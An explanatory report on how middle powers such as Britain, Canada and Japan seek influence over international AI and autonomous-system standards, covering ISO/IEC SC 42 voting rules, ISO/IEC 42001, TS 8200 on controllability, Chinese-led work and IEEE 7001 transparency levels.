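# How middle powers compete to write international standards for AI and autonomous systems

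## Standards, the bodies that write them, and why middle powers want influence

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, test methods or interfaces. Following one is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Countries that cannot match the United States or China in artificial intelligence (AI) have put considerable effort into writing standards for AI and for autonomous systems such as drones and driverless cars, because they hope to shape technology that others build.

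Until the mid-1950s, dockers loaded cargo piece by piece, in crates, sacks and barrels, and reloaded it at every change of vehicle. Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, put the cargo in a steel box that could pass unopened between truck, train and ship, and he later gave the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) free licences to his patents. In 1965, ISO set standards for almost everything about the box, including its dimensions, strength and locks, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025). The main standard today, ISO 668, fixes the outer dimensions, the position of the corner fittings and the maximum gross mass, according to *Key ISO Standards*, a guide from BIC, the bureau that registers containers.

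ISO 668 leaves much about freight containers open. It covers only some of the internal dimensions, and *Series 1 freight containers*, a British Standards Institution catalogue page, refers readers to a separate standard for the rest. Others decide what goes in a container, who builds it and what it costs.

According to World Bank figures, containers raised bilateral trade among 22 industrial countries by nearly 800 per cent over 20 years, compared with 45 per cent for bilateral free trade agreements. These figures cover the whole shift to containers, including new ships and cranes, so the written standard accounts for only part of the increase. But few ports would have bought the cranes without knowing what size of container they would have to lift.

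### Four kinds of standard

ISO 668 is mostly an interface standard, the type that specifies how components fit together or exchange information and leaves their inner workings open. A test-method standard specifies how to measure something without setting a pass mark. A product-performance standard sets the pass mark, such as a minimum strength for a building material. The World Bank's *Navigating the Complex World of Standards and Using Them Effectively* compares measurement standards to a ruler and quality standards to a mark on it.

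A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, but no performance level for what it makes. The best-known example, ISO 9001, covers how a firm tracks defects and acts on customers' complaints. A firm can hold a valid ISO 9001 certificate and make a mediocre product, provided it makes the product consistently and records complaints.

Four kinds of standard could apply to a drone that navigates by itself. An interface standard lets any control station send it orders. A test-method standard defines how engineers count the obstacles it fails to avoid, and a performance standard caps that number. A management-system standard requires the company to appoint someone to review crashes. Trustworthy autonomy means that a system acts without step-by-step human direction and that its makers can show it does so safely and as intended. Interface, test-method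 and management-system standards can help makers show this, but a drone can meet all three and still fly into obstacles, because only the performance standard limits these failures.

Kinds of standards also differ in how easily they spread. Manufacturers can't sell light bulbs that don't fit the socket, so they mostly follow interface standards without being forced to. They often have less incentive to follow safety standards, because an accident may harm someone other than the maker or buyer. The World Bank accordingly finds that standards against harm to third parties are mostly mandatory.

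### The bodies and their members

The members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are countries, each represented by one national organisation. The British seat is held by BSI, not a ministry. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-centred professional body, lets individual experts and companies write standards directly rather than through national delegations. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has more than 900 members from over 60 countries, according to the UK government's digital standards strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026). Most of these members are companies, though national delegations vote at certain stages. In NATO, governments agree the standards themselves, chiefly so that allied forces can use each other's equipment.

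A government that wants its ideas in a standard therefore has to work differently in each body. It can instruct its own officials in NATO, but in IEEE it can do little more than help good engineers attend. Attending is expensive because drafting takes many technical meetings over several years. The World Bank found that developing countries on average sit on fewer than a third of ISO's technical committees. Wider participation tends to lengthen drafting, however. The World Bank found some support for this in ISO's records, but the effect is modest, with each additional country adding about three days to publication. A committee with its secretariat in a high-income country can publish three to four months sooner.

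A firm with enough market power can create a standard by default, without a committee, as Microsoft did with the Word file format. Adobe's PDF began the same way and later became an ISO standard. A country without giant technology firms has no say in that process, which is one reason for it to prefer committees.

### From standard to certificate

A standard does not guarantee that a product meets it. Someone has to check the product, and someone else has to confirm that the checker is reliable. For example, a standard may limit the amount of aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, in milk. A laboratory tests samples using instruments it has calibrated against reference materials traceable to a national measurement standard. An independent body may then certify the milk, which means stating in writing that it meets the limit. Accreditation is official confirmation that a laboratory or certifier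 is competent and impartial. In Britain, the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) to provide it.

The World Bank's *Reaching the Full Potential of Standards with Quality Infrastructure* describes the same chain and adds that private firms, not governments, do most of the checking worldwide, and that a maker may check itself and declare that it complies. Public authorities look for products on the market that break the law, but they typically don't enforce voluntary standards. A company that overstates its compliance with a voluntary AI standard may therefore never be inspected.

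The wider term for this work is assurance, which means measuring a system, judging the evidence and telling others how far they can trust it. Assurance is easier for milk than for AI. Aflatoxin in milk is measured in an agreed unit, and any competent laboratory should get roughly the same answer. Many of the properties people want from an AI system have no such unit, and when a certifier has nothing to measure, it relies on reading documents and interviewing staff instead.

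Skilled auditors are also scarce. The World Bank counts fewer than 100 accredited auditors for ISO standards in Ethiopia, compared with 12,000 in Germany. A country with many auditors can sell their services abroad, so it has a commercial reason to promote standards that call for certificates.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Standards gain force most obviously through law. Legislators can cite a standard and make it compulsory, but more often they set a broad duty and leave the detail to voluntary standards. The European Union's general law on product safety, for example, requires little more than that goods be safe, and voluntary standards supply much of the technical detail. The World Bank defends this practice by arguing that a law fixing the thickness of cable insulation would be out of date as soon as someone invented a better material.

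Through procurement, a government or other large buyer can get suppliers to follow a standard without a new law, by requiring it in tenders. South Korea relied heavily on procurement when it industrialised. It introduced a national certification mark in 1961 and gave products carrying the mark preference in public purchasing, which, according to the World Bank, drove firms to adopt the underlying standards. Procurement reaches only firms that want to sell to the buyer, so its effect depends on how much the buyer spends.

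Trade rules apply to governments rather than firms. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies when a member government needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished. The government must then use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its own rules, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim. The WTO's introductory page, *Technical barriers to trade*, uses the softer phrase "strongly encourages". The article does not require governments to regulate, and it concerns products, so it covers a driverless car more clearly than a chatbot sold as an online service.

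Maidana-Eletti's *International Food Standards and WTO Law* describes two disputes over fish that gave the article its present meaning. In one, Peru challenged a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard covered the same kind of product. The WTO's Appellate Body held that a standard cannot be the basis of a rule that contradicts it. In the other, Mexico used a dolphin-protection standard to challenge American rules on "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. The Appellate Body did not accept the standard as international, because the organisation behind it admitted new members by invitation only.

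The tuna ruling is awkward for middle powers because a text written by a club of like-minded countries carries no weight under Article 2.4 until a body open to all WTO members adopts it. Enforcement has also weakened since the Appellate Body lost its quorum in 2019. In *The Future of Multilateralism*, the former British foreign secretary Hague (2026) points to a stopgap arbitration arrangement that the EU, Britain and Japan have joined.

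Liability and insurance encourage firms to follow standards because firms fear having to pay for an accident. A court can use a recognised standard to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, and an insurer can charge a certified firm less. The World Bank accepts that lawsuits and premiums can make products safer, but only where courts function and insurance markets are mature. Insurers also need past loss data to set prices, and there is hardly any for a new kind of autonomous system.

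### What middle powers want

Maddox, O’Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) define a middle power as "simply a country of international influence that is not the US or China" in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, published in August 2026 by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. This loose definition covers India, Brazil and the Gulf states as well as Canada and Japan, and it doesn't imply that these countries agree on much.

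Middle-power governments tend to give similar reasons for caring about standards, and market access usually comes first. The share of world trade subject to non-tariff measures, such as mandatory standards, rose from about 15 per cent in the 1990s to nearly 90 per cent in the 2020s, according to the World Bank. An exporter whose home rules match the international standard can make one version of its product for both home and foreign markets, and a firm whose method is included in the standard has a head start on its rivals.

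Governments also seek influence for reasons of security and values. The UK government worries that some states use digital standards to extend their control over emerging technologies, and that a badly written standard could permit technology that intrudes on human rights and free speech. Countries that import their most advanced technology have a further motive of their own, because they cannot redesign an American or Chinese AI model but may be able to help write the test it has to pass.

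Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the best-known case for acting together in *Davos 2026*, his address to the World Economic Forum (Carney, 2026). He argued that a middle power that negotiates alone with a great power negotiates from weakness, and that such countries end up competing to be the most accommodating. He proposed different coalitions for different issues, since "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu". On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that nobody would have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", the latter being the giant cloud-computing companies. He mentioned standards in one short sentence, saying that shared ones reduce fragmentation. His argument applies well to technical committees, but he did not explain how a coalition would use them.

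Hague also favours coalitions of middle powers, but he is less optimistic about what they can do without strength of their own. He argues that states that lead in creating a technology will have more say over its rules, and he blames American dominance of social media for the lack of international rules on its harms. He adds that agreements hold only where states have the power and will to uphold them.

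This objection is serious, but it applies more to getting a standard adopted than to drafting it. Drafting takes expertise and patience more than market size, and a country of modest means can supply both. Market size matters once the text is finished, because a large foreign developer that dislikes the standard can usually ignore it.

### Four questions about influence

Judging whether a country has shaped a technology through standards requires knowing whose text went into the standard, who adopted it, what compels anyone to comply, and what developers or operators did differently as a result. Governments like to point to their authorship because it is easy to document and makes good publicity, but it is weak evidence that developers or operators changed what they do.

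Some proposed text is lost or softened during drafting. The World Bank warns that a standard's purpose can become diluted as more participants join. The wording that passes most easily is often the least demanding. National adoption is also a poor guide to whether companies use a standard. In a 2025 survey of 116 ISO members, national bodies adopted unchanged more than 90 per cent of the ISO standards they considered. A new national edition of an AI standard is therefore close to routine, and it can be published without any company using it.

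Even real compliance may change little. Firms can meet a standard that governs paperwork just by producing the paperwork. If a standard records what careful firms already do, those firms will sign up first and carry on as before, while careless firms stay away. A standard's effect on safety depends on its leverage, meaning its ability to make developers or operators act more safely than they otherwise would. It is hard to establish what they would have done otherwise, and a count of certificates doesn't show it. Better evidence would be a fall in accidents that did not also occur in a comparable group without the standard. At the least, there should be a case where a bad result in a test against the standard led engineers to change a design or a company to hold back a release.

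## ISO and IEC: how the AI committee decides, and what ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC write their AI standards together in a subcommittee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which first met in April 2018. JTC 1 is their joint committee for information technology. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, counted 45 participating members, which must vote, and 25 observers. Each country has one vote, so Singapore's counts as much as China's. But by the time countries vote, a small group of experts has usually spent a year or more on the text and settled most of its content.

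### From proposal to publication

The procedure is in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued as a single rulebook for both organisations. The new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, as ISO (2026) told its members in a May letter, and replaced JTC 1's own supplement.

Suppose BSI wants a standard for measuring how reliably an AI system stops when its operator orders it to. BSI fills in a proposal form, justifies the work, supplies a first draft or at least an outline, and nominates a project leader. Members normally have 12 weeks to vote. The project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least five of those in favour nominate experts to work on it. A vote against counts only if it comes with a written justification, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the justification's quality. Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore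 and South Korea could supply the experts, but they would still need two-thirds of the votes.

A working group then turns the outline into a working draft. Nobody votes at this stage. The project leader runs the work, and the committee can appoint an editor, who updates the text on the group's instructions. Both must set aside their national positions. Even so, a proposer that arrives with a complete draft has already chosen the definitions, the structure and the first set of requirements, and anyone who dislikes them has to take part and argue for alternatives.

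Attending the committee's meetings takes a lot of work. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) records 41 teleconferences between April and October 2024 for SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, which Filip leads. One of the group's projects, on assessing the robustness of neural networks, still had to cancel two meetings because nobody had sent contributions. A single well-prepared engineer can have a lot of influence in a group like that.

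When the experts agree on a draft, SC 42 circulates it to all members as a committee draft, for eight to 16 weeks of comments. The committee must respond to every comment but does not have to accept any. Comments can weaken a text more than votes against it can. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If BSI's draft required a system to stop within two seconds in 99 trials out of 100, a comment could turn this requirement into a recommendation to consider appropriate stopping times. The standard would then win approval more easily, but it would no longer set a limit that a system could fail to meet.

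The chair decides when the committee has reached consensus. The Directives define this as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus need not be unanimous, and sustained opposition is not a veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote can settle the matter.

The next stage is the enquiry ballot, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. A text that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the working group makes technical changes, members normally hold a second, six-week vote on a final draft whose technical content they can no longer alter. A project that has not reached this approval stage within 36 months lapses automatically, unless it receives the one extension allowed, of up to a year. Opponents may therefore be able to stop a text without voting against it, by reopening settled points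 until the deadline passes.

### What it takes to block a text, or to pass one

For an enquiry draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments do not count.

Suppose 36 participating members vote and nobody else does. With 26 in favour and 10 against, the draft has 72 per cent support, which is above the two-thirds it needs. But it fails because 27.8 per cent of the votes are against it, and the limit is a quarter. If one of the ten had voted in favour instead, exactly a quarter would have been against and the draft would have passed.

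So among participating members it is the quarter that matters, and supporters need three votes for every vote against them. The number of opponents needed to stop a text depends on how many countries vote:

| Votes counted, all from participating members | Votes against that stop an international standard | Votes against that stop a technical specification |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5 | 7 |
| 29 | 8 | 10 |
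| 36 | 10 | 13 |
| 45 | 12 | 16 |

Abstentions make blocking easier, and SC 42 has a lot of them. Filip's report gives a result of 28 to 1, with 11 abstentions, for a specification on treating unwanted bias. Another ballot, on whether to start work on a proposal about the risks of generative AI, ended 23 to 6, again with 11 abstentions. If the same countries voted the same way on an enquiry draft, two more votes against would stop it.

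Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea have five votes between them. They could block a draft on their own only if 19 or fewer countries voted. In the 36-vote example, they would need five allies, such as Australia, France, Germany, Ireland and Italy. Passing a text is much harder. Against ten opponents, the five would need 25 other supporters.

Observers can block a draft that participating members support, because their votes count towards the one-quarter limit on negative votes but not towards the two-thirds needed for approval. A draft that participating members support by 28 to 8 passes. If four observers then vote against it, 12 of the 40 votes are negative and it fails. Observers' votes in favour are less useful, because they can lower the negative share but cannot help a draft reach two-thirds. When two committees write a text jointly, votes from the partner committee also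 do not count towards the two-thirds, according to JSA, the Japanese Standards Association.

A blocking coalition also has to give technical reasons, because votes against a draft don't count without them. A government may think that a facial recognition standard offends human rights, but its national body has to identify a technical fault in the draft. If two of the ten opponents in the example give no technical reasons, the count becomes 26 to 8 and the draft passes. A country can't make a vote in favour conditional on changes, so if it wants changes it has to vote against the draft and list them.

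A draft that members block as an international standard may still be published as a lesser type of document. After a failed ballot, the committee can revise the draft, drop it, or propose it as a technical specification, which is meant for subjects still under development. A technical specification can contain requirements, but it needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members that vote. The draft that failed as an international standard by 26 votes to 10 would pass as a technical specification with the same votes.

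### Who holds the posts

Americans hold the two most senior positions in SC 42. Wael William Diab is chair until the end of 2027, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute provides the secretariat. Convenors run the working groups below them. The table follows the officer list that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) published in November 2024, with one later change from the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European post in China that follows Chinese standards work.

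| Working group | Subject | Convenor's country |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 | Canada |
| WG 2 | Data | China (United States in 2024) |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | United Kingdom |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Italy |
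| JWG 5 | Language | France |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment | Switzerland |

The groups marked JWG are joint with other committees, and the table gives SC 42's convenor for each. Middle powers hold eight of these ten posts. Britain is especially strong in testing, because the partner committee's convenor is also British. South Korea and Singapore have no convenor on the list, although a South Korean once helped lead a group on governance.

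Convenorships suit countries that cannot assemble large majorities. Under the new rule, reproduced in JISC/JSA (2026), the committee opens a call for candidates for at least six weeks when a convenor's term ends, and if the post is contested, the candidate with the most votes wins. A convenor cannot write the text alone, but can keep one project moving while another waits for the next meeting.

The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) covers a longer period and all subjects, not only AI. The centre, a research institute at the University of Sydney, built a dataset from more than two decades of annual reports, archived web pages and institutional records. It counted each country's secretariats and convenorships in ISO and its secretariats in IEC, and compared these counts with the country's patents and scientific articles.

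China's posts in ISO rose from 21 in 1998 to 373 in 2023, which took it past Britain, France and Japan into third place. South Korea had the next-largest increase in the decade to 2023, but China's posts grew more than five times as fast. Japan also gained posts, while Britain and Germany have lost some since about 2015. In IEC, Germany held 38 secretariats in 2024, or 19 per cent of the total. Japan held 12 per cent, Britain just under 10 per cent and China about 8 per cent.

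Members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023 and more than 90 per cent of IEC's in 2024, so these trends are less alarming for Britain than they look. Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea are among only eight countries with seats on all four main governing boards of ISO and IEC. Canada has seats on three and Singapore on two. Germany holds far more posts than its patents would suggest, whereas Japan, South Korea and China hold fewer. The centre therefore attributes China's rise mainly to its growing economy and research, and finds no sign so far that China has captured either organisation.

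Nationality is a rough measure of whose interests an expert serves. The centre points out that an American company with offices in several countries could pay for experts in several national delegations. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that large technology companies do this in AI. Voting records and the number of proposals each country submits are not public, so the dataset records who held each seat but not whose text entered a standard.

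### China's 29 standards

China makes claims about the standards it leads as well as the posts it holds. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, an official of its State Administration for Market Regulation said the country was leading work on 29 foundational international standards for AI and coordinating 49 standards for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*).

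Eleven months earlier, SESEC listed only 11 standards under Chinese leadership in SC 42, six of them published and five in development. Chinese experts may have started many more projects since then, but the official figure also covers all of ISO and IEC. Of the six published documents, two are full international standards, two are technical specifications and two are technical reports, which under the Directives contain no requirements or recommendations.

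The figure of nearly 400 registered Chinese experts is less reliable. It appears in DoNews' *我国牵头制定29项AI基础国际标准* (2026), a short news item labelled as AI-generated, and 付's account of the same press conference does not include it. The figure also covers AI work across ISO and IEC. SESEC's figure of more than 100 Chinese experts in SC 42 in December 2025 is more reliable. That is still a large delegation for working groups that sometimes cancel meetings for lack of contributions.

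China does not necessarily adopt the international standards it leads. Its experts are leading ISO/IEC TS 25568, a technical specification on risks in generative AI, while drafting a national standard on the same subject. SESEC reports that staff from Alibaba Cloud contribute to both. One of the company's experts expected the national standard to borrow the international framework but change the technical content so much that it would not count as an adoption. Many of the Chinese experts at the meeting SESEC covered wanted to publish the national version first. If they do, Chinese firms will follow a different text from the one Chinese experts negotiated abroad.

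The one claim of foreign use comes from Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, who told the November press conference that European bodies had taken up ISO/IEC 5259-4, a Chinese-led standard on data quality, as a technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. Fu's report does not identify the bodies, and using a standard as a reference is much weaker than being required to follow it.

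### What ISO/IEC 42001 demands

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An advisory group took up the idea in October 2019, SC 42 approved the project plan a year later, and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, so a firm certified to one will recognise most of the other.

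To meet ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells a chatbot to pharmacists first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and whose needs it has to consider, including those of customers and regulators. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it. The company then sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the risks of its AI systems against them and decides how to treat each one. It must separately assess how the chatbot could affect individuals and society.

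An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as training data quality, system design records, information for users and incident reporting. The company has to compare its own measures with this list and produce a statement of which controls it applies, with reasons for any it leaves out. It then has to train its staff, keep records, monitor results, conduct internal audits, hold management reviews and correct any problems it finds.

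ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how often the chatbot may recommend a dangerous dose. Suppose the company finds in testing that 3 per cent of the chatbot's answers on dosage are wrong, and documents its decision that this is tolerable because a pharmacist will check them. An auditor could challenge the reasoning or ask for missing evidence, but could not point to a maximum error rate that the chatbot had exceeded. The company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if a busy pharmacist missed an error and handed over the wrong dose.

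The certificate's scope can also mislead. It covers only the activities that the company put inside its management system, which may be one department or one product line. The certificate also describes the organisation at the time of an audit, and the model underneath the chatbot may change the following week. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees saw such changes as a reason to certify organisations instead of models, because a certificate for a constantly changing model might soon lose its value. That argument has some merit, but it holds only if the organisation's process catches changes in the model.

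ISO/IEC 42001 can still be useful to a company that starts from nothing. Such a company may not have a complete list of its AI systems or anyone responsible for investigating when one fails. An impact assessment may also reveal a harm that nobody had considered. The benefit depends partly on the certifier's competence, which accreditation is supposed to check. The European Commission wanted something closer to product safety for its AI Act, so it asked for a separate quality-management standard.

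Roberts and Ziosi cite the American AI developer Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys as early users of ISO/IEC 42001. Neither case shows that the standard made a product safer, since both companies may already have had most of the required processes.

### Controllability: ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, is closer to the imaginary standard on stop orders. It covers the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another system to intervene in what the AI is doing. Its focus is the machine and the people who must be able to take control of it, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with the organisation.

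TS 8200 sets out a framework of principles, characteristics and methods for controlling AI systems. To control a system, an operator has to be able to observe its state and move it into a different one, such as from driving to standing still. TS 8200 also covers the transfer of control, including the time and other resources it takes and how the system should react if something uncertain happens partway through. For example, if a delivery robot hands over to a remote operator halfway across a road, the operator needs time to understand the scene, and the robot has to do something sensible in the meantime. The document also includes ways to verify and validate control and its transfer.

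These are the right questions for trustworthy autonomy, but because the document applies to AI systems of every kind, it can't set one handover time limit to suit both a delivery robot and a power station. An engineer would have to add numbers to the framework for a particular machine. The document is also a technical specification, which has a lower threshold for approval than a full international standard.

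At its spring 2021 meeting, SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a vote. Filip names Xiaoqi Cao as the editor, and SESEC lists the document among those that Chinese experts led. So the SC 42 text that most directly addresses whether people can stop an AI system came from China, not from a Western government or a middle power. That doesn't make the text worse. Chinese and Western engineers have much the same interest in this subject, and experts from other countries could comment on the drafts.

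There is little evidence that TS 8200 is being used. Filip reports that his working group was drawing on its terms and technical groundwork to draft ISO/IEC 42105, a guide to human oversight of AI systems. That gives TS 8200 some influence, since definitions in one standard tend to reappear in later ones, but it doesn't show that any manufacturer has changed a product to follow it. Companies could be applying TS 8200 without outsiders knowing, because no public register records who adopts which standard.

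### What fifty standards experts said

The lack of records is one reason Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, used interviews for their June 2025 study. They held 50 semi-structured interviews with people chosen for their different positions: those who write standards in the traditional bodies, those who work in rival organisations such as industry consortia, and those in companies and governments who have to use the standards. They included users because the writers have an interest in their own institutions, and one interviewee complained that some writers think ISO should solve every problem.

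The researchers used harmful bias in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, as a test case. Interviewees generally agreed that international standards could help with it. They said the established standards bodies had a strong reputation among governments and industry, orderly procedures, broad international membership and a record of standards that had mattered in other fields. One said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had worked in.

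Interviewees complained that few organisations adopt AI standards, partly because nothing requires them to and partly because consortia and government institutes publish competing guidance, often faster and in closer contact with AI developers. They described a general sense of being overwhelmed by the choice, and saw regulation and certification as the most likely ways to increase adoption.

The committee has many members, but far fewer participate actively. Countries from the Global South often abstain, which helps explain the 11 abstentions in each of the votes in Filip's report. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted corporate specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. Some large technology companies are very active, but interviewees described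 OpenAI as largely absent. A developer can sell its model without an international safety standard, so it has little reason to spend two years negotiating one.

Another common complaint was that the process is slow. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, long enough for developers to replace the models it was meant for. Opening the process to more people has sometimes slowed it further, because newcomers who could not attend regularly would reopen questions that others had nearly settled. The World Bank also found that wider participation adds time, although the delay it measured was small.

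Interviewees also doubted whether engineers' committees should settle questions of value. The American "four-fifths rule" treats a group's selection rate as a possible sign of discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said a system built to a standard that followed this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain. One SC 42 report avoids the problem by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and not addressing fairness.

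Bias, the test case, probably gives a more negative picture than other subjects would, because people disagree far more about what fairness is than about whether a robot should stop when its operator presses the button. Roberts and Ziosi do not present the case as representative. However, the problems of speed and weak incentives would also apply to a standard on stopping.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on well-established problems and management standards, leave detailed test methods for the newest models to faster organisations, and partner with them. They reject replacing ISO altogether with newcomers, as happened with internet standards, because internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work, whereas AI developers need outside pressure to follow safety standards. ISO's standing with governments can help provide that pressure.

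This division of labour is sensible, but it has a drawback for middle powers. ISO, where each country has one vote, would keep the documents about process, while consortia and institutes where most countries have no vote would set the numerical thresholds for passing or failing a system. A government that wanted to influence those thresholds would need its own testing expertise.

### AI agents, in SC 42 and at the ITU

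The next contest is over AI agents, systems that carry out tasks and use other software with little supervision. SC 42's work on human oversight and generative AI is relevant to them, but China is already drafting its own technical guidance. SESEC counted nine national guidance documents on agents in December 2025. Seven cover how agents connect, including how an agent identifies itself, finds other agents, exchanges messages with them and uses outside tools. Experts on the project suggested that these documents might later become voluntary or even mandatory national standards.

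These are largely interface standards, which tend to spread even when no one is required to use them. Chinese manufacturers would start from a much stronger position if they built the connections into phones and cars before bringing the text to SC 42, because other countries would then be commenting on something that already works in millions of devices rather than on a draft.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has its own programme for security and trust standards for AI agents. In July 2026 its security study group wrote to SC 42 in *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme*, inviting the committee to join a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents. The United States Studies Centre considers the ITU's standards arm more open to Chinese influence than ISO or IEC. It cites research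 finding that Chinese companies' share of annual contributions to telecommunications standards there grew from 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021, and participants' complaints about dozens of "low-quality proposals". Middle powers that have spent years placing engineers in SC 42 may need a second team at the ITU.

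## IEEE: standards for autonomous systems written by individual experts

No country has a vote in IEEE, so a government can influence its standards only through people it employs, funds or persuades to participate. British experts did much of the work on IEEE's standard for transparent autonomous systems, and British research grants paid for some of it. It is much less clear whether the standard has changed how anyone builds robots.

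### How a draft becomes an IEEE standard

The *Standards Board Operations Manual* of IEEE SA, the institute's standards arm, sets out the rules for these projects. A committee that wants a new standard submits a project authorisation request. If the Standards Board approves it, the committee has four years to finish the project. The committee can ask for an extension of a year or more, and IEEE can withdraw a project that passes its deadline without an extension.

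A working group then writes the draft in meetings open to anyone interested. Participants must disclose their employer and any other affiliations. The supervising committee must watch for dominance by a company, an individual or an interest group, but the manual sets no limit on how many participants come from one country. A country with many specialists in a narrow field can therefore supply most of a working group.

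When the draft is ready, IEEE invites people to join a balloting group. Anyone with an interest who pays the fees can join until voting starts. Most groups consist of individuals, though in some projects organisations vote instead. Members classify themselves by category, such as producer, user or general interest, and no category may make up more than a third of the group.

At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and fewer than 30 per cent of the returned ballots may be abstentions. At least 75 per cent of the votes for or against the draft must then be in favour. As in ISO, a vote against counts only if it comes with comments.

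Suppose 80 people join and 60 of them vote, just enough for a valid ballot. If 17 of the 60 abstain, 43 votes remain and the draft needs 33 in favour to pass. One more abstention would void the ballot. The one-third cap would allow up to 26 manufacturers among the 80. They could not pass the draft alone, but 11 of them could block it by voting against it.

The working group has to respond to every comment. If it changes the substance of the draft or leaves objections unresolved, the draft goes to another vote. Once a draft has 75 per cent approval, new comments can address only the parts that have changed or are still in dispute. If the remaining objectors won't change their position, the committee should send the draft for final approval, because IEEE has "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly.

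### IEEE 7001: transparency in levels

IEEE published IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, in March 2022, according to the university record for Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The year before, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) had explained the draft and the reasoning behind it. (The P marks a project that IEEE has not yet approved as a standard.) Of the paper's 13 authors, eight gave addresses in Britain, one in Japan and one in Canada. The paper acknowledges several grants from British research councils for work on verifiable autonomy, trust and driverless cars, which is about as close as a government gets to sponsoring a text in IEEE.

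The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Because stakeholders need different information, the draft distinguishes five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale from 0 to 5. An assessor awards a level if the system has the feature that level requires.

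For accident investigators, level 1 is a device that records and plays back the situation around the robot. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements. At level 3 the log follows an open or industry standard and includes the robot's high-level decisions, and at level 4 it includes the reasons for them. Level 5 adds tools that help investigators visualise the log.

For users, level 1 of the scale is a manual and level 2 is an interactive guide. At level 3 the robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can say what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The working group deliberately set the upper levels beyond ordinary practice, and some were still research problems in 2021.

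### Scoring a delivery robot

Winfield and colleagues work through two fictional products, a toy bear and a hospital cleaning robot. The same method works for an imaginary robot that carries groceries along the pavement and has an event recorder. The scores below are based on the paper's summary of the draft.

| Group | Level | What the robot has | What it lacks for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
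| Users | 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| General public | 1 | It is plainly a machine and announces itself as one | Visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it keeps |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A description of the system and of how its maker validated it | A simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 2 | Playback of its surroundings, and a time-stamped log | A standard log format that includes high-level decisions |
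| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1 | A certified quality-management system | An ethical risk assessment |

If the robot rolled off the kerb into the path of a cyclist, the log would show that the sensors detected the bicycle and the wheels kept turning, but not whether the robot miscalculated the bicycle's speed or classified it as parked. A level 4 log would record the reasons for the robot's decisions, giving engineers a much better idea of what to fix, which could prevent another accident.

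A robot needs far less than this to comply, since Level 1 for a single group is enough and a user manual would achieve that. Winfield and colleagues accept that "compliant with P7001" would be misleading by itself, and they want assessments to give the score for each group. The draft also doesn't specify which scores a delivery robot should have. Transparency doesn't ensure safety, since a robot could log its reasons perfectly and still regularly hit cyclists.

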